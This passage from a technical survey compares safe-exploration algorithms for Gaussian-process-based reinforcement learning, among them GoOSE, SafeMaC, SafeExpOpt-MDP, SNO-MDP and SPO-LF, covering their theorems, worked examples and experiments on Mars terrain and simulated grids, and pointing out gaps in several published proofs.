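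Turchetta and colleagues say that GoOSE eventually finds the shortest safe path if a safe path exists. However, the guarantee covers only paths within R̄_ε(S_0), the set of states that could be certified as safe by knowing the safety function to within ε. The printed loop also ends when the goal joins Ŝ_t, so to find the shortest path, the agent has to go on exploring until no optimistic path is shorter than its best certified one.

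### SafeMDP as a special case

If every target has the same priority, GoOSE considers every sufficiently uncertain state that could certify any target and measures the one with the widest interval. SafeMDP uses the same rule, and Turchetta and colleagues call the two methods equivalent in this case.

With a constant priority, GoOSE closely but not exactly matches SafeMDP. SafeMDP counts any uncertified state as a possible gain, while GoOSE counts only states in O_t, which must have a possible way in and a possible way back. Once the upper bounds rule out every route out of a crater, GoOSE therefore stops taking measurements at the rim to certify the floor. The constant priority also reproduces SafeMDP's full exploration only if the oracle keeps proposing uncertified states. With a fixed goal, the agent stops once it has certified that goal or ruled it out.

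### Why any priority function will do

GoOSE's theorem has the same form as SafeMDP's and holds for every priority function, including one that changes between iterations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits only safe states, and after at most t* safety measurements

R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ O_t ⊆ Ŝ_t ⊆ R̄_0(S_0)

The optimistic set starts as the whole map and can shrink until it lies inside the pessimistic set. By then, no upper bound in Ŝ_t is more than ε above its lower bound, so the margin in o_t offsets any remaining gap between them. The optimistic set shrinks this far only if the oracle's proposals require it, and exploration can end much sooner if the goal is easy to reach.

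SafeMDP's proof requires the agent always to measure the widest expander. GoOSE's proof instead counts the measurements at each state. Let n_t(s) be the number of measurements at s so far. Widths never increase, so the current width at s is no larger than it was at any of those measurements, and

n_t(s) · w_t(s)² ≤ Σ w_τ(s)² ≤ C β_t γ_t

where the sum is over the measurements at s. The right-hand inequality is the information bound from SafeMDP's proof. Once n_t(s) reaches C β γ / ε², with β and γ taken at t*, the interval at s is no wider than ε and GoOSE never measures there again. All measurements take place in R̄_0(S_0), so the agent runs out of states to measure after at most |R̄_0(S_0)| times that number.

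In effect, the agent needs at most a fixed number of measurements at each state, and it can take them in any order. It can therefore favour nearby targets to shorten its walks without losing the guarantee of complete exploration, which SafeMDP's proof did not allow.

The theorem's limit on the number of measurements is the same as for exploring everything, so it does not show that having a goal saves measurements. If no safe path reaches the goal, the agent may need that many, because it can give up only after ruling out every route that still looks possible. The evidence for GoOSE's advantage in ordinary cases comes from experiments.

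### What the oracle loses

A corollary covers any oracle whose choices depend only on its observations and the set it chooses from. For such an oracle, there is a set S between R̄_ε(S_0) and R̄_0(S_0) such that the oracle visits the same states as it would if it were given S from the start. Not having S in advance adds at most t* safety measurements. An optimisation method guaranteed to find the best state in a known set should therefore still find it when GoOSE has to discover the set.

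The corollary as stated is too general. For example, an oracle that always proposes the state nearest the middle of the set it receives is deterministic, but its choices shift whenever GoOSE removes a state from O_t, so it can visit states early on that it would not have chosen from S. The argument requires an oracle whose choice stays the same when other states are removed. Oracles that score each state separately and propose the highest-scoring one have this property if they break ties consistently, and this includes the usual optimisation methods.

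### Shortest paths in artificial worlds and on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP on finding a safe path between two given squares. SafeExpOpt-MDP plans its route to keep the total cost low, but it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

The artificial worlds were square grids with sides of 20 to 90 cells, in steps of 10. There were 100 worlds of each size, 800 in total, each with one start and one goal. The agent could move in four directions. The safety values of the moves were drawn from a GP with mean 0.6 and variance 1, and the safety threshold was 0, so on average about 27% of moves were unsafe. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer safety measurements than SafeMDP to find its first path.

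The Mars test used maps from 16 sites with four pairs of start and goal on each, for a total of 64 scenarios. Each map had sides of 100 to 150 squares, and each square was 10 metres wide, so the largest maps covered more than two square kilometres. A move counted as safe if the slope was at most 25° uphill or downhill, which is a height difference of about 4.7 metres over 10 metres. The paper's inequality for this rule has a sign error and would allow any slope.

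The table gives geometric means over the 64 scenarios, as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measurements until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Travel cost of the exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

The count for SafeMDP also stopped at the first path, so GoOSE's 30% is relative to an agent that finds the goal while exploring in all directions. The saving would be larger relative to exploring the whole map.

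GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but its rover travelled about 18 times as far as SafeExpOpt-MDP's, if cost is taken as distance. Like SafeMDP, GoOSE ignores the rover's current position when it chooses a measurement. Its priority includes the path from the start but not the drive to the measurement, so the rover may keep driving back and forth between two routes that look about equally good. SafeExpOpt-MDP accounts for travel in its plan, but it has to solve two MDPs in every iteration.

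Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving targets lower priority the further they are from the agent. The theorem would still hold, since it applies to any priority function. They did not report testing this, so it is unclear how much it would narrow the gap. Travel distance matters a great deal for a real rover, because measuring the slope beneath it takes seconds while driving a kilometre takes days.

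GoOSE saves more computing time than the table shows. If each iteration takes one measurement, GoOSE needs about 11% of SafeMDP's total computing time to find the first path (0.300 × 0.378), and SafeExpOpt-MDP needs about 199% (0.384 × 5.18).

The experiments leave some of the method untested. In both sets of worlds, a move was safe in one direction exactly when it was safe in the other, so a rover could always return safely by the route it had taken. It could not get trapped in a crater, which is the problem SafeMDP's returnable set was designed to prevent. The results also count measurements until a path is found, so they do not cover unreachable goals, where GoOSE should perform worst. They do not include a rate of safety violations either, although the fixed confidence factor weakens the safety guarantee.

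Turchetta and colleagues partly address how to choose the GP's parameters on unknown terrain. For each map, they started from a general prior for Martian slopes and adjusted the lengthscale and standard deviation using 1,000 noisy readings from random locations. They suggest that satellite images could provide such readings. The maps have between 10,000 and 22,500 squares, so this is about one reading for every 10 to 22 squares. Because the readings cover both safe and unsafe ground, a rover without orbital data could not collect them.

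### Several agents with one task

Because GoOSE separates the task from safety, the task is easy to change. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) applies GoOSE to a team of drones that has to spread out over an area. Each drone covers a disc around its position, and the team should cover as much as possible of some quantity, such as gorilla nests. The density of nests and the safe locations are unknown at first, and the drones learn about both from noisy measurements.

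Even with a known density, finding the best positions is computationally hard. A greedy method places the agents one at a time, each where it adds the most new coverage. Coverage has diminishing returns, so with N agents, each placement closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After N placements, at most (1 − 1/N)^N of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% of the optimum.

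SafeMaC uses this greedy method as its oracle and gives each agent its own pessimistic and optimistic sets. It places the discs among locations that could still be safe, using the upper bounds on the density. If the density under the discs is uncertain, the agents aim to measure it where the uncertainty is greatest. If the density is well known but the safety of some covered locations is not, they aim for those locations. Whenever a target lies outside an agent's pessimistic set, the agent uses GoOSE's rule to expand the set towards it. SafeMaC moves the discs if the results change which locations are available to the team.

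In GoOSE, a certified state can drop out of O_t if its upper bound exceeds the threshold by less than the margin ε. The oracle then cannot propose that state, even though the agent is allowed to visit it. SafeMaC also corrects this, by letting its oracle choose from the union of O_t and the certified set.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agents stay safe with high probability and that the final coverage is at least 1 − 1/e times the best achievable within R̄_ε, minus a small error. The limit on the number of measurements is the sum of a limit for safety, which has the same form as SafeMDP's t*, and a limit for the density. The limit for safety again holds for any priority function.

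Prajapat and colleagues tested SafeMaC with three agents on grids of 30 by 30 cells in artificial worlds, among obstacles, and in a simulation of the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary, where cloud cover stood in for dangerous weather. They averaged each result over 50 instances. SafeMaC reached about the same coverage as a two-stage method that explored all the safe ground before optimising coverage, but used up to 50% fewer samples. A method that never took measurements to enlarge its safe set finished quickly, but with much poorer coverage. These results are good evidence that goal-directed expansion helps with tasks other than finding a path. As with GoOSE, the agents choose informative destinations but do not plan informative routes, which Prajapat and colleagues name as a limitation.

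### Where the goal-directed rule fails

The most critical test of GoOSE comes from bandit problems. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) compared it with other safe optimisation methods on a one-dimensional function, a two-dimensional "island" surrounded by unsafe water, and the tuning of a simulated quadcopter that must stay at least half a metre above the ground. GoOSE's oracle proposed the option with the highest upper bound on the payoff. GoOSE failed on the one-dimensional function and the quadcopter, and it did not always need fewer samples than SafeOpt, which has no goal.

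In Turchetta and colleagues' own bandit tests, by contrast, GoOSE approached the best safe option faster than both SafeOpt and StageOpt. Those tests used 40 random functions in one dimension and 10 in two. The results probably differ because how hard it was to expand the safe set differed. In Hübotter and colleagues' one-dimensional task, a method could find the best option only by expanding well beyond the initial safe set.

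Hübotter and colleagues trace the failures to two features of the algorithm. One is that the oracle cannot replace a proposal until GoOSE has either certified it or run out of uncertain states to measure. This is a problem early on, when the upper bounds far from the data are all high, so the oracle may propose a distant option that is in fact poor. It would matter for a rover that searches for ice and picks its destinations as it goes, but it matters less when the destination is fixed, because the proposal is then the task itself.

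GoOSE also expands greedily. It looks for states that could certify a target in a single step and prefers the one it is most uncertain about. Hübotter and colleagues' alternative picks the safe measurement that most reduces uncertainty about the targets, even if certifying them takes several more steps. In the first numerical example, this rule could pick the reading behind the seed state because it helps to certify the neighbour in front, whereas GoOSE cannot pick a reading for that reason.

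They also prove how far the uncertainty about a target can fall. Some uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew the function exactly everywhere it is allowed to measure. This irreducible uncertainty can stall GoOSE's loop when the loop relies on the GP alone.

Another criticism of certifying safety by Lipschitz steps applies only partly to MDPs. On a continuous domain, a method that certifies this way can never certify an option beyond an unsafe barrier, because the same step would also certify everything in between. A method that uses the GP directly can, and in one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples it finds a separate safe region that SafeOpt never finds. A bandit agent can sample such a region directly, but an agent in an MDP has to travel there through other states, so a rover that certifies a plateau behind an impassable ridge gains nothing unless there is also a safe route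 around the ridge.

Their rule for choosing measurements would still suit an MDP, with Ŝ_t as the set of possible measurements and the uncertified states on the way to the goal as the targets. Their guarantee does not cover this use because it assumes the agent can try any safe option at any time.

### Successors since 2025

Later work has applied GoOSE's pair of sets to other problems. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) uses operators similar to GoOSE's to tune a controller while keeping its performance above a required level. The states are parameter settings, and the algorithm expands the pessimistic set towards a promising setting, which serves as the goal. In an illustrated run, the goal is outside the pessimistic set after 5 trials. The algorithm reaches the goal after 15 trials and finds the best setting after 28.

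*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor for MDPs. It keeps GoOSE's way of choosing measurements but changes the sets so that the agent stays safe when its moves have random outcomes. The paper also applies the method to a robot arm that must push past identical-looking bottles of unknown weight and friction. The safety feature is how far a bottle tips. Each bottle has its own GP over the arm's position relative to that bottle, so earlier readings remain useful after the bottle moves. The arm may go only where every bottle is safe. This region can shrink as the bottles move, so a safe way back is no longer guaranteed.

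When the agent is stuck, GoOSE would rule the goal out. In Shinde and colleagues' version for continuous spaces, the program can instead lower the confidence factor by 1% at a time, down to a set minimum, until it finds new states to explore. This makes the goal easier to reach, but only by accepting weaker evidence of safety for the states where the evidence was insufficient before. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the program could report the lower factor to a user, who decides whether to accept it before the robot moves. For a machine that cannot survive a single error, that seems much safer than lowering the factor automatically.

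## Collecting reward under an unknown safety constraint

With GoOSE, an oracle picks the destinations, and the agent measures safety only to find a safe route to them. A rover that should gather as much scientific value as possible over a whole mission has a harder task, because it doesn't know which ground is valuable or which is safe, and it can learn about both only by driving.

The agent has to divide its time between measuring safety, measuring reward, and returning to states it already knows are rewarding. Measurements at the edge of the safe set may expand it, but the states there may yield no reward. Time spent in a state known to be rewarding earns reward but does not expand the safe set.

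Since r(s) already stands for the safety feature, write ρ(s) for the reward at state s. The agent should maximise the discounted sum

ρ(s_1) + λρ(s_2) + λ²ρ(s_3) + …

while keeping r(s) ≥ h at every step. The discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A second GP models the reward, with its own kernel and its own confidence factor α_t. It gives each state an upper bound ρ⁺(s) and a lower bound ρ⁻(s) on the reward.

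### SafeExpOpt-MDP

*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeExpOpt-MDP, the first algorithm in the SafeMDP family for this problem. The agent measures safety and reward at every state it enters, then sorts all states into three classes. Safe states belong to SafeMDP's safe ergodic set Ŝ_t. Unsafe states are those whose safety feature must lie at or below the threshold, plus certified states without a certified way back. All other states are uncertain.

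The agent then solves two planning problems. The optimistic one treats every uncertain state as safe and gives each state a value Ĵ, and the pessimistic one treats every uncertain state as unsafe and gives a value J̄. Both include a bonus for visiting states whose reward is poorly known. The agent moves to the neighbouring state in Ŝ_t with the highest

ηĴ + (1 − η)J̄ = J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄)

where the weight η lies between 0 and 1. The difference Ĵ − J̄ measures how much the agent could gain if the uncertain ground turned out to be safe. It is large near uncertain ground that might be rewarding and zero where the uncertain ground would not improve the plan, so the agent investigates safety only where reward is at stake.

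Wachi and colleagues tested the method with η = 0.5 on 100 random worlds of 30 by 30 squares, with 100 iterations in each, and on two maps of Mars. The first map covers 40 by 30 metres. The second divides an area of 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres around Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover, into squares 25 metres wide. On both maps, a simulated rover earned one point for each step inside a region of scientific interest and nothing elsewhere.

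| Method | Random worlds (share of best possible) | First Mars map | Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | 0.740 | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP collected the most reward of the three learning methods and explored the least ground in all three settings. In the random worlds, it explored 7.4% of the map, compared with 10.6% for SafeMDP. Its average reward there was only 0.034 higher than that of Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which is about 1.2 standard errors if the spreads reported with the averages are standard deviations over the 100 runs. The Mars figures appear to come from one scenario each.

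At Holden Crater, not knowing the reward lowered the rover's score far more than not knowing which ground was safe. The score rose from 67 to 78 when the safe ground was known, and to 458 when the rewards were known as well. The reward is zero everywhere outside the region of interest, so the rover had no basis for choosing a direction and moved at random until it found that region.

### Why SafeExpOpt-MDP can get stuck

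SafeExpOpt-MDP does not guarantee that the agent explores everything it should. Its one theorem is that, after enough steps, the weighted value the program computes is close to the same weighted combination of the true optimistic and pessimistic optima. An agent can satisfy this and still earn little reward, because the optimistic optimum may rely on states that the agent never gets to enter.

Suppose two certified squares lie side by side. Home gives a reward of 1 per step and the border square gives 0.2. Beyond the border square is an uncertain square, one unit away, where the agent hopes for a reward of 3. The agent can wait on any square, and λ = 0.9. Counting the reward on arrival, the next move has these values:

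| Next square | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value | Average (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 27.2 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Home | 25.5 | 10.0 | 17.7 |

The agent goes to the border square and stays there as long as the third square remains uncertain, which may be forever. With h = 0, L = 1 and r = 0.5 at the border, the safety feature of the third square could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, and no number of readings at the border would certify that square as safe. If it is safe, correct confidence intervals will never rule it out either. The agent then earns 0.2 per step, a fifth of what it could earn at home.

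Lowering η doesn't solve the problem. Below about 0.32, the agent prefers home and never investigates the third square, even in worlds where one reading at the border would have certified it as safe. SafeMDP avoids this problem because it stops measuring a state once the confidence interval there is narrow enough. GoOSE avoids it by dropping any goal that would be unreachable even if the remaining uncertainty resolved favorably.

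*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) describes the same trap in a later algorithm with a similar rule for choosing moves. When the best next state lies outside the certified region, the agent has to take its second-best action, which is often to stay where it is.

The three classes can also keep the agent from exploring a branch that may be safe. In the earlier six-state example, state E was certified, but its only way back led through the uncertified state F. SafeExpOpt-MDP, as printed, puts E in the unsafe class and removes it from the optimistic problem too. This cuts off the branch behind E, so even a large reward at F or G would give the agent no reason to find out whether F is safe. Using upper bounds to check the way back, as GoOSE does for its optimistic set, keeps the branch open.

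### SNO-MDP: safety first, then reward

SNO-MDP (safe near-optimal MDP), which Wachi and Sui introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, works in two stages instead of balancing all three activities at once. The agent first enlarges its safe set, then stays inside that set and collects reward. Once the set is fixed, the agent can ignore any remaining uncertainty about safety and treat the rest as an ordinary reward problem.

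The two stages come from StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). StageOpt's second stage tries the option with the highest upper bound on its payoff. In an MDP, the second stage also has to plan routes.

Stage one is SafeMDP's exploration with its expander rule. The agent measures both safety and reward on the way to each target, so it starts stage two knowing something about the rewards. Wachi and Sui suggest that the agent could prefer routes through poorly known states, but in their experiments it took the shortest route.

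In stage two the agent plans as if every reward were at its upper bound, by solving

J(s) = max [ρ⁺(s′) + λJ(s′)]

over the states s′ in Ŝ_t that it can reach from s in one move. For example, a square with an estimated reward of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.4 and α_t = 3 has an upper bound of 0.5 + √3 × 0.4 ≈ 1.19. The agent prefers it to a well-measured square with a reward of 1. If the uncertain square is as good as hoped, the agent has gained. If it is worse, the readings there lower the upper bound and the agent goes elsewhere. This principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, is standard in reinforcement learning. It is harmless here because the agent applies it to reward only and chooses among states that are already certified.

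### Stopping the exploration early with ES²

Stage one would make a rover map a distant plain before collecting anything, even if it had already found a rich site near its landing point and had little to gain from the mapping. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test called ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety), which runs during stage one.

The test uses an auxiliary MDP whose states are the optimistic safe set O_t. Its rewards are deliberately biased against staying:

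- a state in Ŝ_t has its lower bound ρ⁻(s) as reward
- a state in O_t outside Ŝ_t has its upper bound ρ⁺(s)

The program computes the best policy for this MDP and collects in a set Y_t the states that the policy would enter next from each state of Ŝ_t. If Y_t lies inside Ŝ_t, stage one ends. The reasoning is that learning more about safety isn't worthwhile if the agent would stay in Ŝ_t even when rewards there are as low as possible and the unknown states are safe and have rewards as high as possible.

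For example, suppose three states, A, B and C, are in a row. The agent can wait at any of them or move to a neighbour, and λ = 0.9. A and B are certified, with reward lower bounds of 0.8 and 0.3. C is uncertain. Waiting at A forever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.

| | Upper bound on the reward at C is 0.7 | Upper bound on the reward at C is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best move from A | stay at A, worth 8.0 | go to B, worth 13.8 |
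| Best move from B | go to A, worth 8.0 | go to C, worth 15.0 |
| States the policy enters, Y_t | A | B and C |
| Result | stop exploring safety | continue |

In the first case, going from B to C and straight back would be worth only 7.45, so the policy never leaves the certified states. In the second, waiting at C is worth up to 15, so the policy leads there from both A and B. The agent does not follow this second policy because C is still uncertified, and it just continues with stage one.

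The test covers every certified state, including those the agent has no reason to visit. If the upper bound at C were 0.83, an agent at A would do best to stay there, but an agent at B would do slightly better at C, so exploration would continue.

SNO-MDP also uses a less restrictive definition of O_t than GoOSE does. GoOSE rebuilds the set outwards from the certified states, whereas SNO-MDP keeps any state whose own upper bound on safety is at least h, provided there is still a possible way in and out. A high-reward state that the agent could never certify can therefore keep ES² from ending stage one. The agent would still stop eventually, because SafeMDP's usual condition on the accuracy ε still applies. Wachi and Sui don't define the starting set O_0, but it must contain every state for the test to make sense. Otherwise, the auxiliary MDP would at first leave out distant rewards, and exploration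 could stop too soon.

### Weighting uncertain ground by its chance of being safe

ES² assumes that all of O_t will turn out to be safe, so a rich square with a 1% chance of being safe can keep stage one going. P-ES², the practical version, uses the probability that the state is safe according to the GP,

p(s) = Pr[r(s) ≥ h] = Φ((μ(s) − h)/σ(s))

where μ and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation for the safety feature and Φ is the normal distribution function. In its auxiliary MDP, a move towards s succeeds with probability p(s). Otherwise the agent falls into an artificial state with no reward and no exit. The values then satisfy

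V(s) = max p(s′) [ρ′(s′) + λV(s′)]

where ρ′ is the same biased reward as before.

Suppose that in the second case C has a 50% chance of being safe, while A and B are almost certainly safe. Going from B to C is now worth 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 7.5) ≈ 4.1, because the agent's best option from C is to return to A, which is worth 7.5. This is less than the 8 the agent gets by going from B to A, so it stops exploring.

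The formula penalises uncertain ground more than its risk justifies, because it applies p(s′) again on every step, even when the agent only waits. If C is safe on the first step, it is safe on the next, but in the auxiliary MDP an agent waiting at C with p = 0.9 has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps. In the example, P-ES² would stop exploring unless C were at least 92% likely to be safe. If the risk were counted only once, entering C would be worthwhile at a probability of about 53% or more.

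Even a single bet overstates the agent's risk, because in stage one the agent tests C from states already certified as safe. If C fails, the agent loses only some time and can return to A. Exploring could therefore be worthwhile at a much lower probability, depending on how many measurements the test takes. For this reason P-ES² has no optimality guarantee, and Wachi and Sui offer it as a version that does better in practice. Neither stopping test affects safety, since both only decide when the agent stops enlarging the certified set.

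### What the theorems promise

SNO-MDP's first theorem gives the same guarantees of safety and complete exploration as SafeMDP's, but t* now counts moves instead of measurements. It is the smallest whole number t that satisfies

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C · |R̄_0(S_0)| · D / ε²

The only new factor is D, here the diameter of the whole MDP, which is the number of moves between the two states furthest apart.

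In the earlier 100-state example, the limit was 6.6 million measurements with the determinant confidence factor. If those states form a 10-by-10 grid, D is 18 and the same calculation gives a limit of about 150 million moves. The increase is somewhat more than 18-fold because β_t and γ_t also grow with t.

D should be the diameter of the safe set, as in Murali and colleagues' bound. Wachi and Sui define it for the full MDP, where a path may cross unsafe states that the agent must avoid. On an open 40-by-30 grid, D is 68, but a winding safe corridor through the same grid can be several hundred moves long.

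The second theorem concerns reward. Let V*(s) be the value of the best policy that stays within R̄_ε(S_0). With high probability, for all but t* time steps, the agent's policy satisfies

V(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − V_max · (δ + Σ/ρ_max)

where ρ_max is the largest possible reward and V_max = ρ_max / (1 − λ) is the value of receiving it forever. The quantity Σ bounds the remaining uncertainty about rewards and shrinks roughly as 1/√t*. The term with δ covers the chance that the safety intervals are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee already allows a loss of 5% of V_max before any uncertainty about reward.

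The argument relies on stage two being optimistic. By then, Ŝ_t contains every state the best policy visits, and every upper bound is at least the true reward, so the planned value J is at least V*. If the reward intervals along the agent's route are also narrow, the agent receives almost J, and therefore almost V*.

The printed proof bounds the uncertainty in those intervals at every state by an average over the measurements, but the information bound does not justify this for a state that the agent has never visited. If a certified square's reward is unrelated to that of its neighbours, readings elsewhere do not reduce its uncertainty. Stage one visits only the squares it needs for safety, and t* does not depend on how hard the reward is to learn. A sound limit would need a second term for learning the reward, like the separate term for density in SafeMaC's limit.

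### A gap in the guarantee for ES²

A third theorem extends the near-optimality guarantee to SNO-MDP with ES². It replaces t* with the time when the test ends stage one. The error term is usually larger because the agent has measured the reward fewer times by then.

The theorem does not hold as printed, because after an early stop the agent may only use the states in Y_t. In the first case above, Y_t contained only A. Suppose B's true reward is 1.8, but the agent hasn't measured it well and its lower bound is still 0.3. The test uses only the lower bound, so the result is the same, and the agent stays at A, collecting at most 1 per step, even though B is a certified square next door with a higher reward. The error in the proof is the assumption that the truly best move always leads into Y_t.

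Letting the agent use all of Ŝ_t in stage two would fix this case, but the test still would not be fully reliable, because an uncertain state can be valuable for the states it leads to. Suppose the agent can wait at A but has to leave B and C after each visit. The lower bounds at A and B are again 0.8 and 0.3, and the upper bound at C is 1.2. The test undervalues C because it counts B at its lower bound. Alternating between B and C therefore looks worse than waiting at A, and exploration stops. If the true rewards are 0.9 at A, 1.8 at B and 1.2 at C, an agent that starts from B can earn 14.8 by alternating between B and C, but only 13.3 by alternating between B and A.

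A stricter test would compare two plans, one over all of O_t with every reward at its upper bound and one inside Ŝ_t with every reward at its lower bound. The agent would stop exploring safety once the first plan was worth at most a small amount more than the second, because further exploration could gain at most that amount. SafeExpOpt-MDP uses a similar difference, Ĵ − J̄, to attract the agent rather than to decide when to stop. This test would often end stage one later than ES² does, because the agent would first have to learn the rewards inside its safe set more accurately.

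### The GP-Safety-Gym test

Wachi and Sui built a simulation environment called GP-Safety-Gym, in which a square's colour shows its reward and its height shows its safety. Each world is a 20 by 20 grid with random rewards and safety values, and the agent can stay put or move in four directions. Both GPs have a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 2 and prior variance 1. The confidence factors are fixed at α_t = 3 and β_t = 2, and λ is 0.99.

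After moving to stage two, SNO-MDP with ES² reached the same average reward as an agent that knew everything in advance. SafeMDP's average reward stayed lower, and SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck in a local optimum after expanding its safe set too little. P-ES² reached a high reward sooner than ES². The plotted runs in the workshop version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* last 400 actions, equal to the number of squares in the grid.

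No method took an unsafe action, but staying safe was unusually easy in this test. The agent could observe the reward and safety of the neighbouring squares as well as its own, so it had a reading of the next square before entering it.

This makes a large difference with the kernel exp(−d²/8), which the first numerical example also used. There, a reading at one square left a standard deviation of 0.48 at its neighbour, whereas a direct reading of the neighbour with the same noise would have left less than 0.1. The GP-Safety-Gym results therefore support SNO-MDP's method of collecting reward much more than they support its safety on squares it has not observed.

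### The Mars test

On the 40-by-30 Mars map described earlier, the rover measured only the square it was on, as far as the description shows. The reward was a random smooth function, so most places offered some reward. The table gives the total reward for the episode, relative to that of an agent that knew the rewards and which ground was safe.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
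| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP collected less reward than SafeExpOpt-MDP, even though only SNO-MDP has an optimality theorem. The theorem covers only the steps after stage one, and on this map stage one used up too much of the episode. Nearly all of SNO-MDP's advantage comes from ES², which raised the reward by about 60%. P-ES² added little more. The table has no spreads, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.81 may well be due to chance.

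The discount factor of 0.9 in this test probably helped ES² stop early. At that factor, a reward 40 moves away counted for about 1.5% of its value and rarely justified more exploration. With GP-Safety-Gym's factor of 0.99, the same reward would count for 67%. A rover on a long mission would need a factor near 1, so ES² would reduce its exploration by less.

SafeMDP's score depends heavily on the kind of reward. In the 2018 test, which used a map of the same size at the same stated coordinates, the reward was zero outside one rectangle, and SafeMDP earned 5 of a possible 63 points (8%). With a smooth reward that is positive everywhere, even an agent that ignores reward collects a fair amount as it moves around.

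### Learning about both at once

SNO-MDP models reward and safety with two unrelated GPs, so measuring one tells the agent nothing about the other. SPO-LF, the algorithm of Wachi, Wei and Sui, assumes that both depend on the same features, which a robot can observe from a distance with a camera or a laser scanner. Each state has a feature vector φ(s), and its reward and safety are each an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features. The agent has to learn one set of weights for reward and another for safety.

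Under this model, uncertainty about reward and uncertainty about safety are proportional to the same quantity, which depends only on the features of the states visited so far. A step that reduces one therefore also reduces the other. This lets the agent follow the most promising reward from the start and switch to expanding its safe set only when its preferred next state isn't certified as safe. It then heads for the certified states with the most informative features. Without this switch, the agent often got stuck.

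In a test on a 25-by-25 grid, SPO-LF reached near-optimal reward sooner than a two-stage method with the same model of reward and safety. This is fair evidence that the strict order of SNO-MDP's stages adds time when features are shared. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, while a version that ignored safety averaged 3.4 and random moves averaged 49.0. However, the agent received ten safety samples with their features in advance, and it could see the features of a 7-by-7 area in front of it.

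The SNO-MDP approach, which uses a GP over positions, did not reach near-optimal reward in that test. The comparison is hardly fair, because each square had random features, so neighbouring squares had unrelated safety values. This breaks the regularity assumption that a GP over positions relies on.

SPO-LF has theorems on safety and near-optimal reward but none on complete exploration, since the agent expands its safe set only when pursuing reward requires it. This seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent meant to collect reward. The near-optimality theorem still requires a planning horizon longer than the number of steps needed to explore the whole safe region in the worst case.

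None of these theorems limits how much reward the agent loses while exploring. Cumulative regret measures this loss. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) defines it as the total gap, over all episodes so far, between the agent's performance and that of the best policy with full knowledge, and requires safety in every episode. If an agent spends a million moves mapping worthless ground, the reward it loses on each move adds to its cumulative regret, whereas SNO-MDP's theorem places no limit on losses during the first t* moves.

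Algorithms designed for low regret do not always keep the agent safe while it learns. SVAE, from *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), keeps an outer estimate of the safe part of the MDP, which includes every action that would be safe if its cost were the lowest plausible value. An agent that chooses from such an estimate may take an unsafe action before it has enough data to rule that action out. SNO-MDP also keeps an outer estimate, O_t, but uses it only to decide whether to continue exploring, not which states the agent may enter.

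## Random, unknown and time-varying environments

SafeMDP assumes that each move has only one possible result, which the agent knows in advance, and that a safe state stays safe. All of these assumptions may fail for a robot on loose ground or in changing light. A reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper asked whether they could relax the assumption of deterministic transitions. In the published version, they acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for MDPs in general, but add that in their framework "uncertainty about the environment is captured by the safety feature".

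### Moving the uncertainty into the safety feature

This works well in the Mars test because only climbs can fail there, and the agent attempts a climb only after certifying that the slope is safe. Every move it makes therefore ends where the model predicts. The same holds for any task in which a move that doesn't end where the model predicts counts as unsafe.

The argument fails when a move can go wrong without causing damage. Suppose one move in ten leaves the rover one square to the left of its target. If slips count as unsafe, no move is safe and the rover can never leave its seed. If they count as safe, the agent certifies moves whose results it cannot predict, and it may be unable to follow its planned route back. The safety feature gives each move a number that doesn't indicate where the rover will end up.

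The safety feature could instead be the probability that a move goes as planned, with a threshold of, say, 0.99. But then a path of certified moves is no longer safe as a whole. Over 100 moves that each just meet the threshold, the rover has a 37% chance of staying on its path.

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, make the same objection to GP-based methods in general, because a GP models uncertainty about a fixed world, not randomness in the world itself. This matters for rovers, which can slip. Moldovan and Abbeel, who cite the same engineering guide as the SafeMDP paper, write that the Mars Science Laboratory can climb only slopes of up to 5° without slipping, whereas SafeMDP's test treats climbs of up to 25° as certain to succeed.

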